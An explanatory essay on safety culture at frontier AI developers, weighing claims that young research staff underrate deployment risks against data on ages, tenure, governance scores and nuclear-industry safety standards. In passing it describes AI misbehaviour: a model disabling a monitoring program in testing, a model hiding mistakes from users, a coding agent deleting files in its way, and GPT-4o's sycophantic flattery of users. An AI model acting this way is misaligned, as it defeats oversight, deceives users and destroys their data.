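# Safety culture at frontier AI developers, and whether their young research staff appreciate deployment risks

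## Who builds frontier AI, and what is said about their youth

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics of these companies often say that the staff are gifted young people with too little experience of life and of large organisations to judge what can go wrong once a model is in use. This criticism is part of a wider argument about safety culture, the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much attention safety gets when it competes with other aims. Assessing it requires facts such as who works at these companies, who approves a release and how old the staff are, but there is little public information about their ages.

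### Staff, releases and safety frameworks

The complaint concerns research staff, the scientists and engineers who design, train and test the models. Several companies give nearly all of them the same title, "member of technical staff", despite large differences in seniority and task. They may do capabilities work, safety work or both. Capabilities work is meant to make models able to do more, and includes assembling the training data, running the training, and refining the resulting model so that it follows instructions. Safety work is meant to find or reduce the harm a model may do, for instance by checking whether it will help a user build a weapon.

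A figure for "employees of AI companies" includes many people who have never trained a model. SignalFire (2026), an investment firm that tracks employment records, found that the mix of jobs at six frontier developers was becoming more like that at large technology companies. Personnel and recruiting staff made up 9.2% of the developers' workforce, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%, all higher shares than at the large companies.

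Deployment means putting a model to use. In external deployment, customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it. In internal deployment, the company's staff and systems use it to write code or run experiments, sometimes well before customers do. Deployment risk is the chance and severity of harm from either type. The risks range from misuse and faulty products to loss of control, where a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

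Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy in which the company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, research staff run the tests and write up the results, and senior executives, who answer to a board of directors, decide whether to release the model.

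Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, suggests that research staff have little formal power over the company. A body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of the board. A company organised by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Employees will receive a special class of stock that carries a vote only on certain matters. These rules determine who can replace the people who approve releases, though they do not decide any particular release.

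### Reich, Bracy and a rival diagnosis

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University. "AI researchers are more like late-stage teenagers," Reich told the magazine *Esquire*. Reich added that "their frontal cortex is massively underdeveloped" (this part of the brain helps to restrain impulses) and that their sense of social responsibility suffers as a result. The news site Futurism picked up the remark the same week in an undated story, which a Lifeboat Foundation repost, *Stanford Director* (2023), places in May 2023. Reich was then associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Reich's curriculum vitae also lists a role in 2024–2025 as senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute, a government body.

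Reich had earlier used the same image to describe the field, although on its own the remark sounds like a comment on people's ages. In the interview Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he compared the field with medicine and law and said, "AI science is like a late-stage teenager." Computer science began only in the 1950s and 1960s, and people with degrees in it became socially powerful only in the 2000s, so the field has had little time to develop professional norms.

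Reich's evidence was about institutions. Hospitals have ethics committees, and biomedical researchers must submit their plans to a review board. When one scientist broke the moratorium on editing the genes of human embryos, colleagues barred him from meetings, journals refused his articles, and the Chinese government imprisoned him. In Reich's experience, almost nobody can name an AI scientist whom the profession has cast out over a model. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*, an account of a talk Reich gave at Stanford, reports that he told the scientists and engineers there that the main worry was the near-absence of frameworks to guide their research, not their individual moral compasses.

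The two readings lead to different remedies. If a profession has no settled norms, a 50-year-old researcher has no more of them to draw on than a 25-year-old, and hiring older people would help only if they came from a field that has such norms, such as medicine. Futurism conceded that the people leading the AI race are adults, with adult brains, who are making conscious choices. Reich's comparison concerns a young profession and gives no information about anyone's age, so it is poor support for a claim that the staff are too young.

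In December 2025, Robert Booth's report from Silicon Valley for *The Guardian* quoted Catherine Bracy as saying that the young people building AI have "very little life experience". Bracy founded TechEquity, a group that campaigns on the technology industry's economic effects. Life experience covers more than age or years in a job. It presumably includes having depended on a hospital or a school, lost work, or watched an organisation fail, which are the kinds of situations in which other people will encounter AI products. Her criticism is harder to test than one about age because payroll records don't measure life experience.

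Booth's report also included a competing explanation from an unnamed senior researcher. In this researcher's view, young staff mean well but are less practised in corporate politics. They may see a danger as clearly as anyone, but they have not yet learned how to make a large company act on it, including whom to approach, when to put an objection in writing, and how far to trust a manager's assurances.

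A third account hardly concerns youth. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the writer Jasmine Sun described two attitudes common in the industry. Many people accept near-term disruption because they expect technology to bring longer and happier lives. Many also believe that somebody will build the most powerful systems whatever they themselves do, so even a seriously worried employee may see no point in stopping. A person can hold either attitude at any age and while understanding the risk.

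All of this evidence is testimony from Bracy, an outside critic, an anonymous senior researcher, and Sun, who is reporting impressions. It shows that informed people explain the same behaviour in incompatible ways, but it is little help in determining which explanation fits most of the staff.

### Ages

Booth's report compared examples of young people in AI with the chief executives of the largest US companies, whose median age is 57. This comparison is not very informative, because people usually reach the top job at a large company late in their careers, so almost any group of engineers will look young beside them. The examples were also chosen by a journalist rather than sampled. A fairer test would compare research staff at frontier developers with technical staff elsewhere.

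Figures exist for half of that comparison. Burleigh (2026), in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent*, reported data from Pave, which sells software for managing pay. Between January 2023 and August 2025, the average age of employees rose from 34.3 to 39.4 at large public technology companies and from 35.1 to 36.6 at large private ones, a group that then included OpenAI and Anthropic. A workforce that nobody joined or left would have aged by about 2.6 years over that period. The public companies aged by twice as much, so they must have been losing young people or hiring older ones. The private companies aged by only 1.5 years, so turnover was keeping their workforce younger than it would otherwise have been, though an average in the mid-thirties is still far from late adolescence. Pave's categories cover the whole sector and every kind of job, so they are only a rough guide to the ages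 of a research team at a frontier developer.

Recent hiring data suggest that AI companies in general are relying less on new graduates. SignalFire found that entry-level hiring had fallen since 2019 by about 65% at twelve large technology companies and by about 76% at early-stage startups. The twelve include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Burleigh also described research from Harvard Business School and the business school INSEAD on startups that build their products and processes around AI. These startups employ around 15% fewer entry-level workers than conventional startups, their share of senior employees is about 20% higher, and their staff more often hold advanced degrees. Most of them use models that others trained, so the research is better evidence about the labour market around the frontier developers than about the developers themselves.

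Part of the impression of youth comes from a different group, the founders of startups. *25 is the new 30 when it comes to AI founders* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported an analysis by the investment firm Antler of "unicorns", startups worth more than a billion dollars. The average age of founders of AI unicorns fell from 40 in 2020 to 29 in 2024, while the average for all unicorn founders had risen to 33. Antler's partner thought it was probably too soon for a firm conclusion. These figures do not apply to research staff. A 29-year-old founder who sells an application built on another company's model has no part in deciding how that company tests it, and the Harvard and INSEAD findings suggest that young founders may well be hiring people older than themselves.

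No frontier developer appears to publish an age breakdown of its research staff. It is plausible that many of them are young, and visitors to the developers' offices keep remarking on it, but nobody has published a figure. Anthropic's move to the stock market might have produced one, but US securities rules require a company to disclose the ages only of its directors and executive officers. The workforce figure that drew attention was revenue per employee, which Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported as $6.6 million, close to the $7.2 million of the chip maker Nvidia.

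### Tenure

Tenure, the time a person has spent in their present job or company, is easier to estimate, because growth alone limits it. If a company with 100 employees doubles in a year and nobody leaves, it ends the year with 200 people, half of whom have less than a year's tenure. After a second such year it has 400 people, and three quarters of them have been there for less than two years. In general, if headcount multiplies by *g* every year and nobody leaves, the share of staff with under *n* years' tenure is 1 − 1/*g*ⁿ.

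Real companies have grown faster than that. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic, early in its history, grew from 85 employees to 300 within a year. Even if none of the 85 had left, 215 of the 300 (72%) would have been there for less than a year.

Departures slightly raise the share of staff with under two years' tenure. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier SignalFire study, which found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. As an illustration, if the original 100 employees in the example stayed at Anthropic's rate and the company still reached 400 after two years, 80 of them would remain and the share of newer staff would rise from 75% to 80%. At OpenAI's rate, it would rise to about 83%. Growth has the larger effect, since a company that doubles every year will consist mostly of newcomers even if nobody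 leaves.

Employees with short tenure can still be experienced, since many of those who leave one frontier developer go to another. The same study found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Someone who makes that move at forty, after ten years of training models, has a tenure of zero but knows the work very well. They don't yet know the new company, including which of its rules people follow and who will listen to a complaint. A 26-year-old researcher who joined when there were fifty employees knows the company well but has less experience of the work. If most of a company's new arrivals are in sales, finance and recruiting, its research staff may also have been there considerably longer than the company-wide figure implies.

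### The claim in three premises

Put as an argument, the critics' complaint needs three things to be true:

1. The research staff at frontier developers are inexperienced.
2. Inexperience makes people underrate hazards.
3. The judgement of research staff affects what the companies deploy.

The argument that young research staff make AI deployment riskier assumes that they are as inexperienced as they look, that inexperienced people judge hazards less well than others, and that research staff influence deployment decisions. The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false. If executives decide everything and research staff only supply what they are told to, the executives' age matters instead.

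The evidence of inexperience is uneven so far. Fast growth guarantees short tenure across a company. Staff are probably young, but their ages are unmeasured, and there is no measure of what Bracy calls "life experience". A critic who treats these as interchangeable can overstate the case, for example by using founders' ages to draw a conclusion about the people who run safety tests.

Psychologists and researchers who study dangerous occupations have examined for decades whether inexperience leads people to underrate hazards. Data on whom frontier developers employ cannot settle that question. Reich's analogy assumes the link by appealing to the adolescent brain, but research staff with doctorates are past adolescence, and the analogy was never about their brains.

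Research staff do not approve releases, which weakens the critics' case about their influence on deployment. The case is stronger when it comes to daily work, because staff choose which tests to run and decide whether an odd result deserves a second look or a mention in the report to executives. Executives can weigh only the hazards that are reported to them. Changes in how technology companies are organised may be adding to this influence. SignalFire found that an engineering manager at the large companies now supervises about twelve engineers, 14% more than in 2019, and that senior engineers without managerial duties increasingly take on work as broad as directors once did. If frontier developers are organised in the same way, which SignalFire's comparison of job types makes likely but does not show, many technical judgements there get only a light review from above. Fried's revenue figure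 also means that a small number of people build systems that are used very heavily, though it does not measure harm.

The anonymous senior researcher agrees with the critics that young staff are inexperienced, but denies that this blinds them to danger. In the researcher's view, the problem is that the dangers they see do not change what the company does. Sun instead describes people who see the risk and go ahead anyway. If either account is right, training young researchers to recognise hazards would teach them something they can already do.

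Others accept that the researchers have a narrow focus but defend it. They argue that breakthroughs come from people who can give research their whole attention, so a company does better to let them do that and make others responsible for deployment risk.

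## What a safety culture is and how AI developers compare

Researchers can safely concentrate on research and leave deployment risk to others only if the company as a whole pays enough attention to safety. The nuclear industry has spent decades trying to define "enough" and how an outsider could recognise it. Several groups now use its ideas to grade AI developers, mainly from what the companies publish about themselves.

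### The nuclear industry's definition

The term "safety culture" comes from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). People soon used the term in different senses, so the group published a definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Safety culture is the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

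The characteristics are features of the organisation, such as its reporting lines, budgets, training and audits. The attitudes are how people approach their work, such as whether they question an instruction that looks wrong. The definition covers both because managers build the framework and staff at every level decide how to respond to it. A well-designed review process is of little use if the reviewers approve everything they are sent.

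Giving safety "overriding priority" means putting it first when aims conflict. A plant operator's safety policy should state clearly that safety comes before production and project schedules. A company does not meet this condition if it stops taking safety seriously when a competitor announces a launch date.

The last phrase requires attention to be in proportion to each hazard's significance. A company that worked for months to stop a model from swearing but took only an afternoon to check whether it could help build a weapon would fall short, however many people it employed on safety. Somebody therefore has to judge how significant each hazard is. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of reactor operation. AI developers have a much shorter record, and people disagree widely about the gravest risks, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a company meets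 it. Only the words "nuclear plant safety" make the definition specific to reactors, and the IAEA's later *Safety Culture* page replaces them with "protection and safety".

The experts expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already". They therefore added that following good procedures mechanically is not enough, because safety work also takes alertness and sound judgement. They also said that large organisations should have an internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management, and enough experienced staff to do safety-related work without undue haste. Fast-growing AI developers may find it hard to meet the staffing requirement. If most people in a company arrived within the past two years, newcomers probably learn many of its habits from other newcomers.

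### Climate, documents and private opinions

Safety climate is what staff say about safety at work at a given time, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. It can change within weeks of an accident while reporting lines, incentives and habits stay the same. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades for AI developers from the Future of Life Institute, describes one climate measure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, considers it best practice for a company to have an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it compiled on the reporting culture of nine companies contains no such survey result.

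A company can publish a safety framework that few of its staff use. *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), by the same IAEA advisory group, warns that excellent procedures on paper are very different from procedures that staff understand and apply. When staff see no reason for a requirement, they start to work around it, and the habit can spread from minor rules to vital ones. If an AI developer made researchers fill in a long form for every trivial experiment, they could come to treat the form for a dangerous experiment as a formality too.

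Private opinions become part of a safety culture only when they affect what people do at work. A researcher may believe that advanced AI could kill millions of people and still approve a test report without reading it.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate these differences. At Alder, the staff are deeply worried about AI, but executives decide on launches and nobody else can stop one. At Birch, the staff think the risks are exaggerated, but a binding rule forbids launching any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of cyberattack skills.

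Suppose each company builds a model that scores above the threshold. Birch cancels the launch, whatever its staff think. Alder's staff write memos, and its executives read them but release the model on schedule. Birch is safer when somebody foresaw the hazard and knows how to measure it.

Suppose both models have a fault that no rule covers, such as encouraging distressed users to rely on them instead of seeking help. Somebody at Alder notices the fault, though the launch goes ahead, while probably nobody at Birch looks for it. Users of both models suffer the same harm at first, but Alder has information that its board or a regulator could later act on.

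Birch's rule may also weaken, because staff who aren't worried have little reason to design demanding tests or to object if executives raise the threshold. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that four real companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels.

Neither company has a good safety culture in the IAEA's sense, because Alder lacks the framework and Birch lacks the attitudes. Alder would still do better in an opinion poll about AI risk, and Birch would do better in a review of published policies. A climate questionnaire could also mislead, because people at Birch have no concerns to raise and could truthfully say that they feel free to raise them. Birch would benefit if its staff appreciated risk better, whereas Alder needs to change who can stop a launch.

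### Stages and habits

Most companies' safety cultures fall somewhere between good and bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, borrows a five-level scale from safety engineering, ordered from worst to best: pathological, reactive, bureaucratic, proactive and generative. If a tester reports that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes from users, managers in a pathological culture deny the problem or blame the tester. Reactive managers act only after a customer has been harmed. Bureaucratic managers log the report, check it against a threshold and close the file. Proactive managers look for the same behaviour in other models before release. In a generative culture, people at every level are already looking for such faults, and the report soon reaches everyone who could use it.

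The IAEA's 2002 report describes a simpler, three-stage progression. A company first treats safety as compliance with outside rules. It then sets its own safety goals, but specialists run the work with little involvement from other staff. Eventually, a large proportion of the staff help to improve safety. The experts cautioned that different parts of one organisation can be at different stages. They also thought a company cannot skip the early stages, because it still needs rule-following and good engineering later.

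Leaving deployment risk to a specialist team while researchers build models resembles the middle stage. The IAEA's experts saw that stage as progress but thought it does not by itself win the commitment of individuals and teams. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) explains why this commitment matters at AI developers. People several levels below senior management create and observe the risks, and someone may discover a new one by chance. A researcher who regards safety as another department's job may not recognise a new risk or report it.

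Some organisations, such as naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, run hazardous operations for years with few serious accidents. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five habits of these "high-reliability organisations". All five apply to AI development:

- They are preoccupied with failure, including small failures. If a model switches off a monitoring program in one test out of 2,000, testers with this habit investigate that run instead of simply reporting a 99.95% pass rate.
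- They are reluctant to simplify. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.
- They watch day-to-day operations closely, which at an AI developer includes internal deployment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so staff were using the model widely before outside testers had finished.
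- They prepare to recover from failures and learn from them. In 2025 somebody twice made unauthorised changes to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and one of the changes led it to make racially charged statements. xAI then published the instructions and promised to keep them up to date. The institute gives December 2025 as the date of the latest update.
- They defer to expertise, so the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. A junior tester who understands a dangerous result could then hold up a launch that a vice-president wants.

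A company with the last of these habits could make good use of young staff. Their age would matter less than whether they understood the problem and whether others listened to them.

Researchers found these habits mainly by studying organisations that already had good safety records, so it is hard to tell how much each habit contributed. Aircraft carriers and control centres also repeat similar operations thousands of times, whereas a frontier developer's models change every few months. But according to Kroll and colleagues, organisations like carriers and control centres can sometimes stay safe even when their technical components are unreliable, provided that people actively manage the components' limits. This finding carries over well to AI developers, because AI models are also unreliable components.

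### Why a company cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, warn against adopting such a list as a programme. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture as if it were an operating system to install. In their view, a culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. It affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but somebody still has to take those actions and make them last.

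Training can make a junior pilot more likely to override a senior one by making rank less of a barrier. Whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster. An AI developer can likewise invite its staff to object to a launch, but the invitation changes little if executives decide again how much weight to give an objection each time someone raises one.

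Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had the formal parts of a safety system. A stress test by its risk department showed that the bank's bond holdings were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adjusting a test after a model fails it.

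Appointing an official critic can fail in a similar way. In experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or when colleagues saw it as a formality. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

The paper also lists conditions that have preceded disasters elsewhere, including constant rush and hostility to bad news. It treats rapid product cycles, talk of an "AI race" and safety reviews without veto power as the AI equivalents. Its cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often rushed or secretive organisations avoid disaster. The paper rejects the focus on hypothetical future AI catastrophes that is central to the Future of Life Institute's work. Both still hold that a company's internal organisation affects AI risks,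 and this agreement gives the paper's conclusions some weight.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should have to show that their risks are below set limits, and it included safety culture among the evidence they could offer. If Kroll and colleagues' warning is right, training certificates and job titles would give regulators weak evidence of safety culture. Records of occasions when an employee's concern delayed or changed a launch would be much stronger evidence.

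### How the developers score

For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports and five companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each expert graded only the areas in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for the C+ it had received in the previous edition.

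*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies using only their safety frameworks. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

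Both assessments include a separate result for governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and how staff can report concerns:

| Developer | Safety Index: overall | Safety Index: governance | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Stelling and colleagues: governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 20% | 12% |
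| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | F | 16% | 16% |

Both assessments rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they differ on the lower-ranked companies. xAI failed on governance in the index, yet it scored slightly higher on governance than Google DeepMind and Meta in the study of frameworks. The study scored what companies had written down, while the index's experts could also consider how companies had behaved. The study also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was in place before the company dropped its pause pledge in February 2026.

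OpenAI has an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, that reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee, but only 50% for the committee's ability to challenge management, because the leaders can decide without it. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group.

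The case for this advice follows from the IAEA's definition. If leaders who also answer for revenue can set aside a safety recommendation, safety is an overriding priority only when they choose to make it one. But an advisory group can be wrong or too cautious, and a group that nobody could overrule would need some accountability. As a further check at OpenAI, a board committee can review the leaders' decisions and the board can reverse them, but the board can use that power well only if it hears about the disagreement in time.

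Culture has a small effect on the grades. The index's most relevant indicator, on reporting culture and whistleblowing, is one of four in governance, which is one of six areas. If the experts had weighted the four indicators equally, this one would have determined about 4% of a company's overall grade (1/4 × 1/6). An indicator on risk governance in another area also partly concerns culture. The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document.

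In the study of frameworks, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for its plans to make risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. xAI and Anthropic each scored 50%, xAI for saying it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, and Anthropic for compulsory training in information security. Neither the statement nor the training shows how staff at these two companies behave when safety conflicts with a deadline.

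There are other reasons for caution. Staff at SaferAI wrote the study, and they disclose that the non-profit helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. G42 came third. The index also uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

The choice of judges may also matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the index's experts are known for their concern about advanced AI. The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to modify. Mistral argued that outside scrutiny of such models is a safeguard.

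### The European Union's measure

European regulators have also begun to address culture. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The drafters' statement on *AI Act Documents* describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to comply with their legal duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the code commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture".

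The code gives examples of this in practice. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, leaders should set the tone from the top. Companies should give staff incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, as well as enough independence to assess risks without bias. Employees should use internal channels to report problems, and managers should respond appropriately. The Future of Life Institute cites another example, reminding workers every year of the whistleblower protection policy.

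A company could satisfy some of these examples more easily than others without changing its conduct. A chief executive can set the tone in a speech, and a personnel department can send an annual reminder. A reporting channel that staff use and managers respond to is harder to fake, because a regulator could ask how many reports came in and what happened to them. Those numbers would still need interpretation, since a year without reports may mean that staff had nothing to report or that they did not trust the channel.

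### Documents and daily conduct

Assessments based on documents can still show outsiders what they can hold a company to, such as a policy naming a person who can halt a launch, and when a firm promise has become vague. Stelling and colleagues found, for example, that xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments between February and August 2025.

A document is much weaker evidence of how people behave. A company may do more than it promises in writing, perhaps because detailed promises create legal liability, or it may do less. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on tests and limitations, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

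Accounts from inside the companies reveal more about daily work. In July 2025, anonymous xAI employees leaked internal documents and messages about "Project Skippy" to the news site Business Insider. The Future of Life Institute includes the episode in its evidence. xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations so that Grok could learn to recognise human emotions. Employees worried that their likenesses could be misused and that the consent form gave the company "perpetual" rights to the data. The leak suggests that at least some of them trusted a journalist more than their managers, though it concerned their own privacy and not the risks of a model to the public.

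In the institute's other cases, the two sides disagree about what happened. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and the company gave sexual discrimination as its reason. An engineer at Google DeepMind told a British employment tribunal that Google had dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. Neither case shows how a typical team handles a worrying test result.

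The institute found no recent reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic, and none at all at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. This could mean that staff raise problems successfully inside the company, have few problems to raise, or are afraid to speak. Cases that reach the press or a court are a poor sample of ordinary working life, and counting them is not a good way to compare companies.

The IAEA's 2002 report suggests questions that would assess daily conduct more directly, such as whether staff can remember the organisation's safety goals, whether safety is the first item on the agenda when senior managers meet, and whether people still follow procedures when maintenance falls behind schedule. At an AI developer, an inspector could answer a version of the last question by comparing the tests staff planned for a model with those they completed before launch, and asking who agreed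 to drop the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors look for this kind of evidence, such as whether a company searches for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. An inspector would need access to internal records and staff, which neither group of graders had.

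## What it means to appreciate a deployment risk

Critics say that research staff at frontier developers do not appreciate what can happen when a company deploys a model. This is a claim about what goes on in people's minds, which is harder to inspect than test records or incident reports. Appreciation covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others.

### Five parts

Take a researcher who is testing a coding agent, a model that works on a customer's computer without step-by-step instructions. In a few tests the agent has deleted files that got in its way. To appreciate the risk of releasing it, the researcher has to do five things:

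1. Know that the hazard exists. Someone who reads only the pass rate may never learn about the deletions.
2. Judge its likelihood. One deletion in a hundred jobs and one in a million call for different responses.
3. Weigh its severity. The same fault could cost a hobbyist an afternoon or a hospital its appointment records.
4. Treat it as their own concern, instead of leaving it to the safety team or to customers who should have kept backups.
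5. Act on it, by fixing the agent, asking for a delay, or at least putting the deletions in the report.

The remedy depends on which part of appreciating the risk is missing. A researcher who has never heard of the deletions needs a better test report, and one who underestimates how often they happen needs more data. If the researcher knows how often they happen but thinks dealing with them is somebody else's job, the company should make it part of the researcher's job. If a manager has already refused to delay deployment, the researcher needs more power over that decision. "Young researchers don't appreciate the risk" is therefore at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

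Worrying about AI is different from appreciating a deployment risk. A researcher who dreads a machine takeover may give no thought to an agent deleting files, while a calm colleague may check the deletion log every morning. Agreeing that "safety matters" is even weaker evidence of appreciation, because someone who would release the agent tomorrow and someone who would hold it for a month can both agree.

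### Two researchers

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and she approves her model's launch on schedule. Karl puts the chance at 0.1%, but he delays his model's launch because nobody can explain one of its test results.

If the true chance were 5%, Ruth's estimate would be too high by a factor of two and Karl's too low by a factor of fifty. Ruth is better at judging likelihood, but Karl is better at acting and probably at treating a problem as his own, since he could have left the odd result to someone else.

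Ruth's views may be consistent. Her 10% covers everything the industry will ever release. If she spreads it evenly over 1,000 releases, each one carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and she may think the benefits of her own model are worth that. But the same reasoning would justify each of the other 999 launches, and the total risk would still be 10%.

Karl does not have to believe in catastrophe to have a good reason for holding the launch. When the people who built a model cannot explain its behaviour, the cause may be an ordinary fault that would hurt customers. He could still be holding the launch out of habit or fear of blame. The odd result might also be a fault in the test, in which case the delay will have cost money without protecting anyone.

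Ruth might be better at listing the ways AI could go wrong over the next decade, but Karl is the safer person to put in charge of a launch. The critics are complaining about what happens when models go into use, so Karl has more of the appreciation they find lacking. A survey that measured only estimates of the probability of catastrophe would rank Ruth higher.

### Underrated by what standard?

Saying that someone underrates a risk means comparing their estimate of it, or their tolerance for it, with a standard. Older industries have such standards, and MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), written by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, sets out several. The engineer wants an international ban on superintelligence and is not a neutral judge of AI companies, but the industrial figures do not depend on that opinion.

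Very roughly, oil and gas companies routinely accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source of danger. The average American has about the same annual risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, and crewed launches have failed closer to 1% of the time. Everyone involved in those missions knows the odds and has decided that the work is worth the risk, which is not true of the people who live near a refinery or use a chatbot.

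When more lives are at stake, mature industries demand a much lower probability of an accident, and they don't begin an operation unless they can show it is safe. In one extreme case, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of this was higher than 3 in a million.

Ruth's 10% is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Even Karl's 0.1% is more than 300 times the limit, so both would have to resign under Compton's rule. Like Ruth, several heads of leading AI companies have stated or implied probabilities of catastrophe far above 3 in a million and continued to build, as MIRI's engineer points out.

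These comparisons are rough, because a probability for AI as a whole covers many years, while the refinery figure covers one hazard in one year, and neither accounts for benefits. A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows the failure rate. An engineer assessing a valve can look up how often similar valves have stuck. Even a record with no failures is informative if it is long enough. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* clean trials an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. An industry therefore needs about 30,000 accident-free plant-years to show from experience alone that an annual risk is below 1 in 10,000.

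A large industry can accumulate that much experience, but a developer that replaces its model every few months cannot, because one model's record is only weak evidence about the next. So nobody can show that a researcher's estimate of the gravest risks is below the true rate. A critic can still show that the researcher ignored evidence or accepted odds that other industries would refuse.

It would help if the companies published their own risk estimates. Engineers in mature industries tell decision-makers the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. MIRI's engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company has underestimated the risk or has estimated it correctly and accepted it.

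Smaller faults are easier to judge if they are visible. Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when it is needed. AI developers have both kinds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's own report, says that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

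### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

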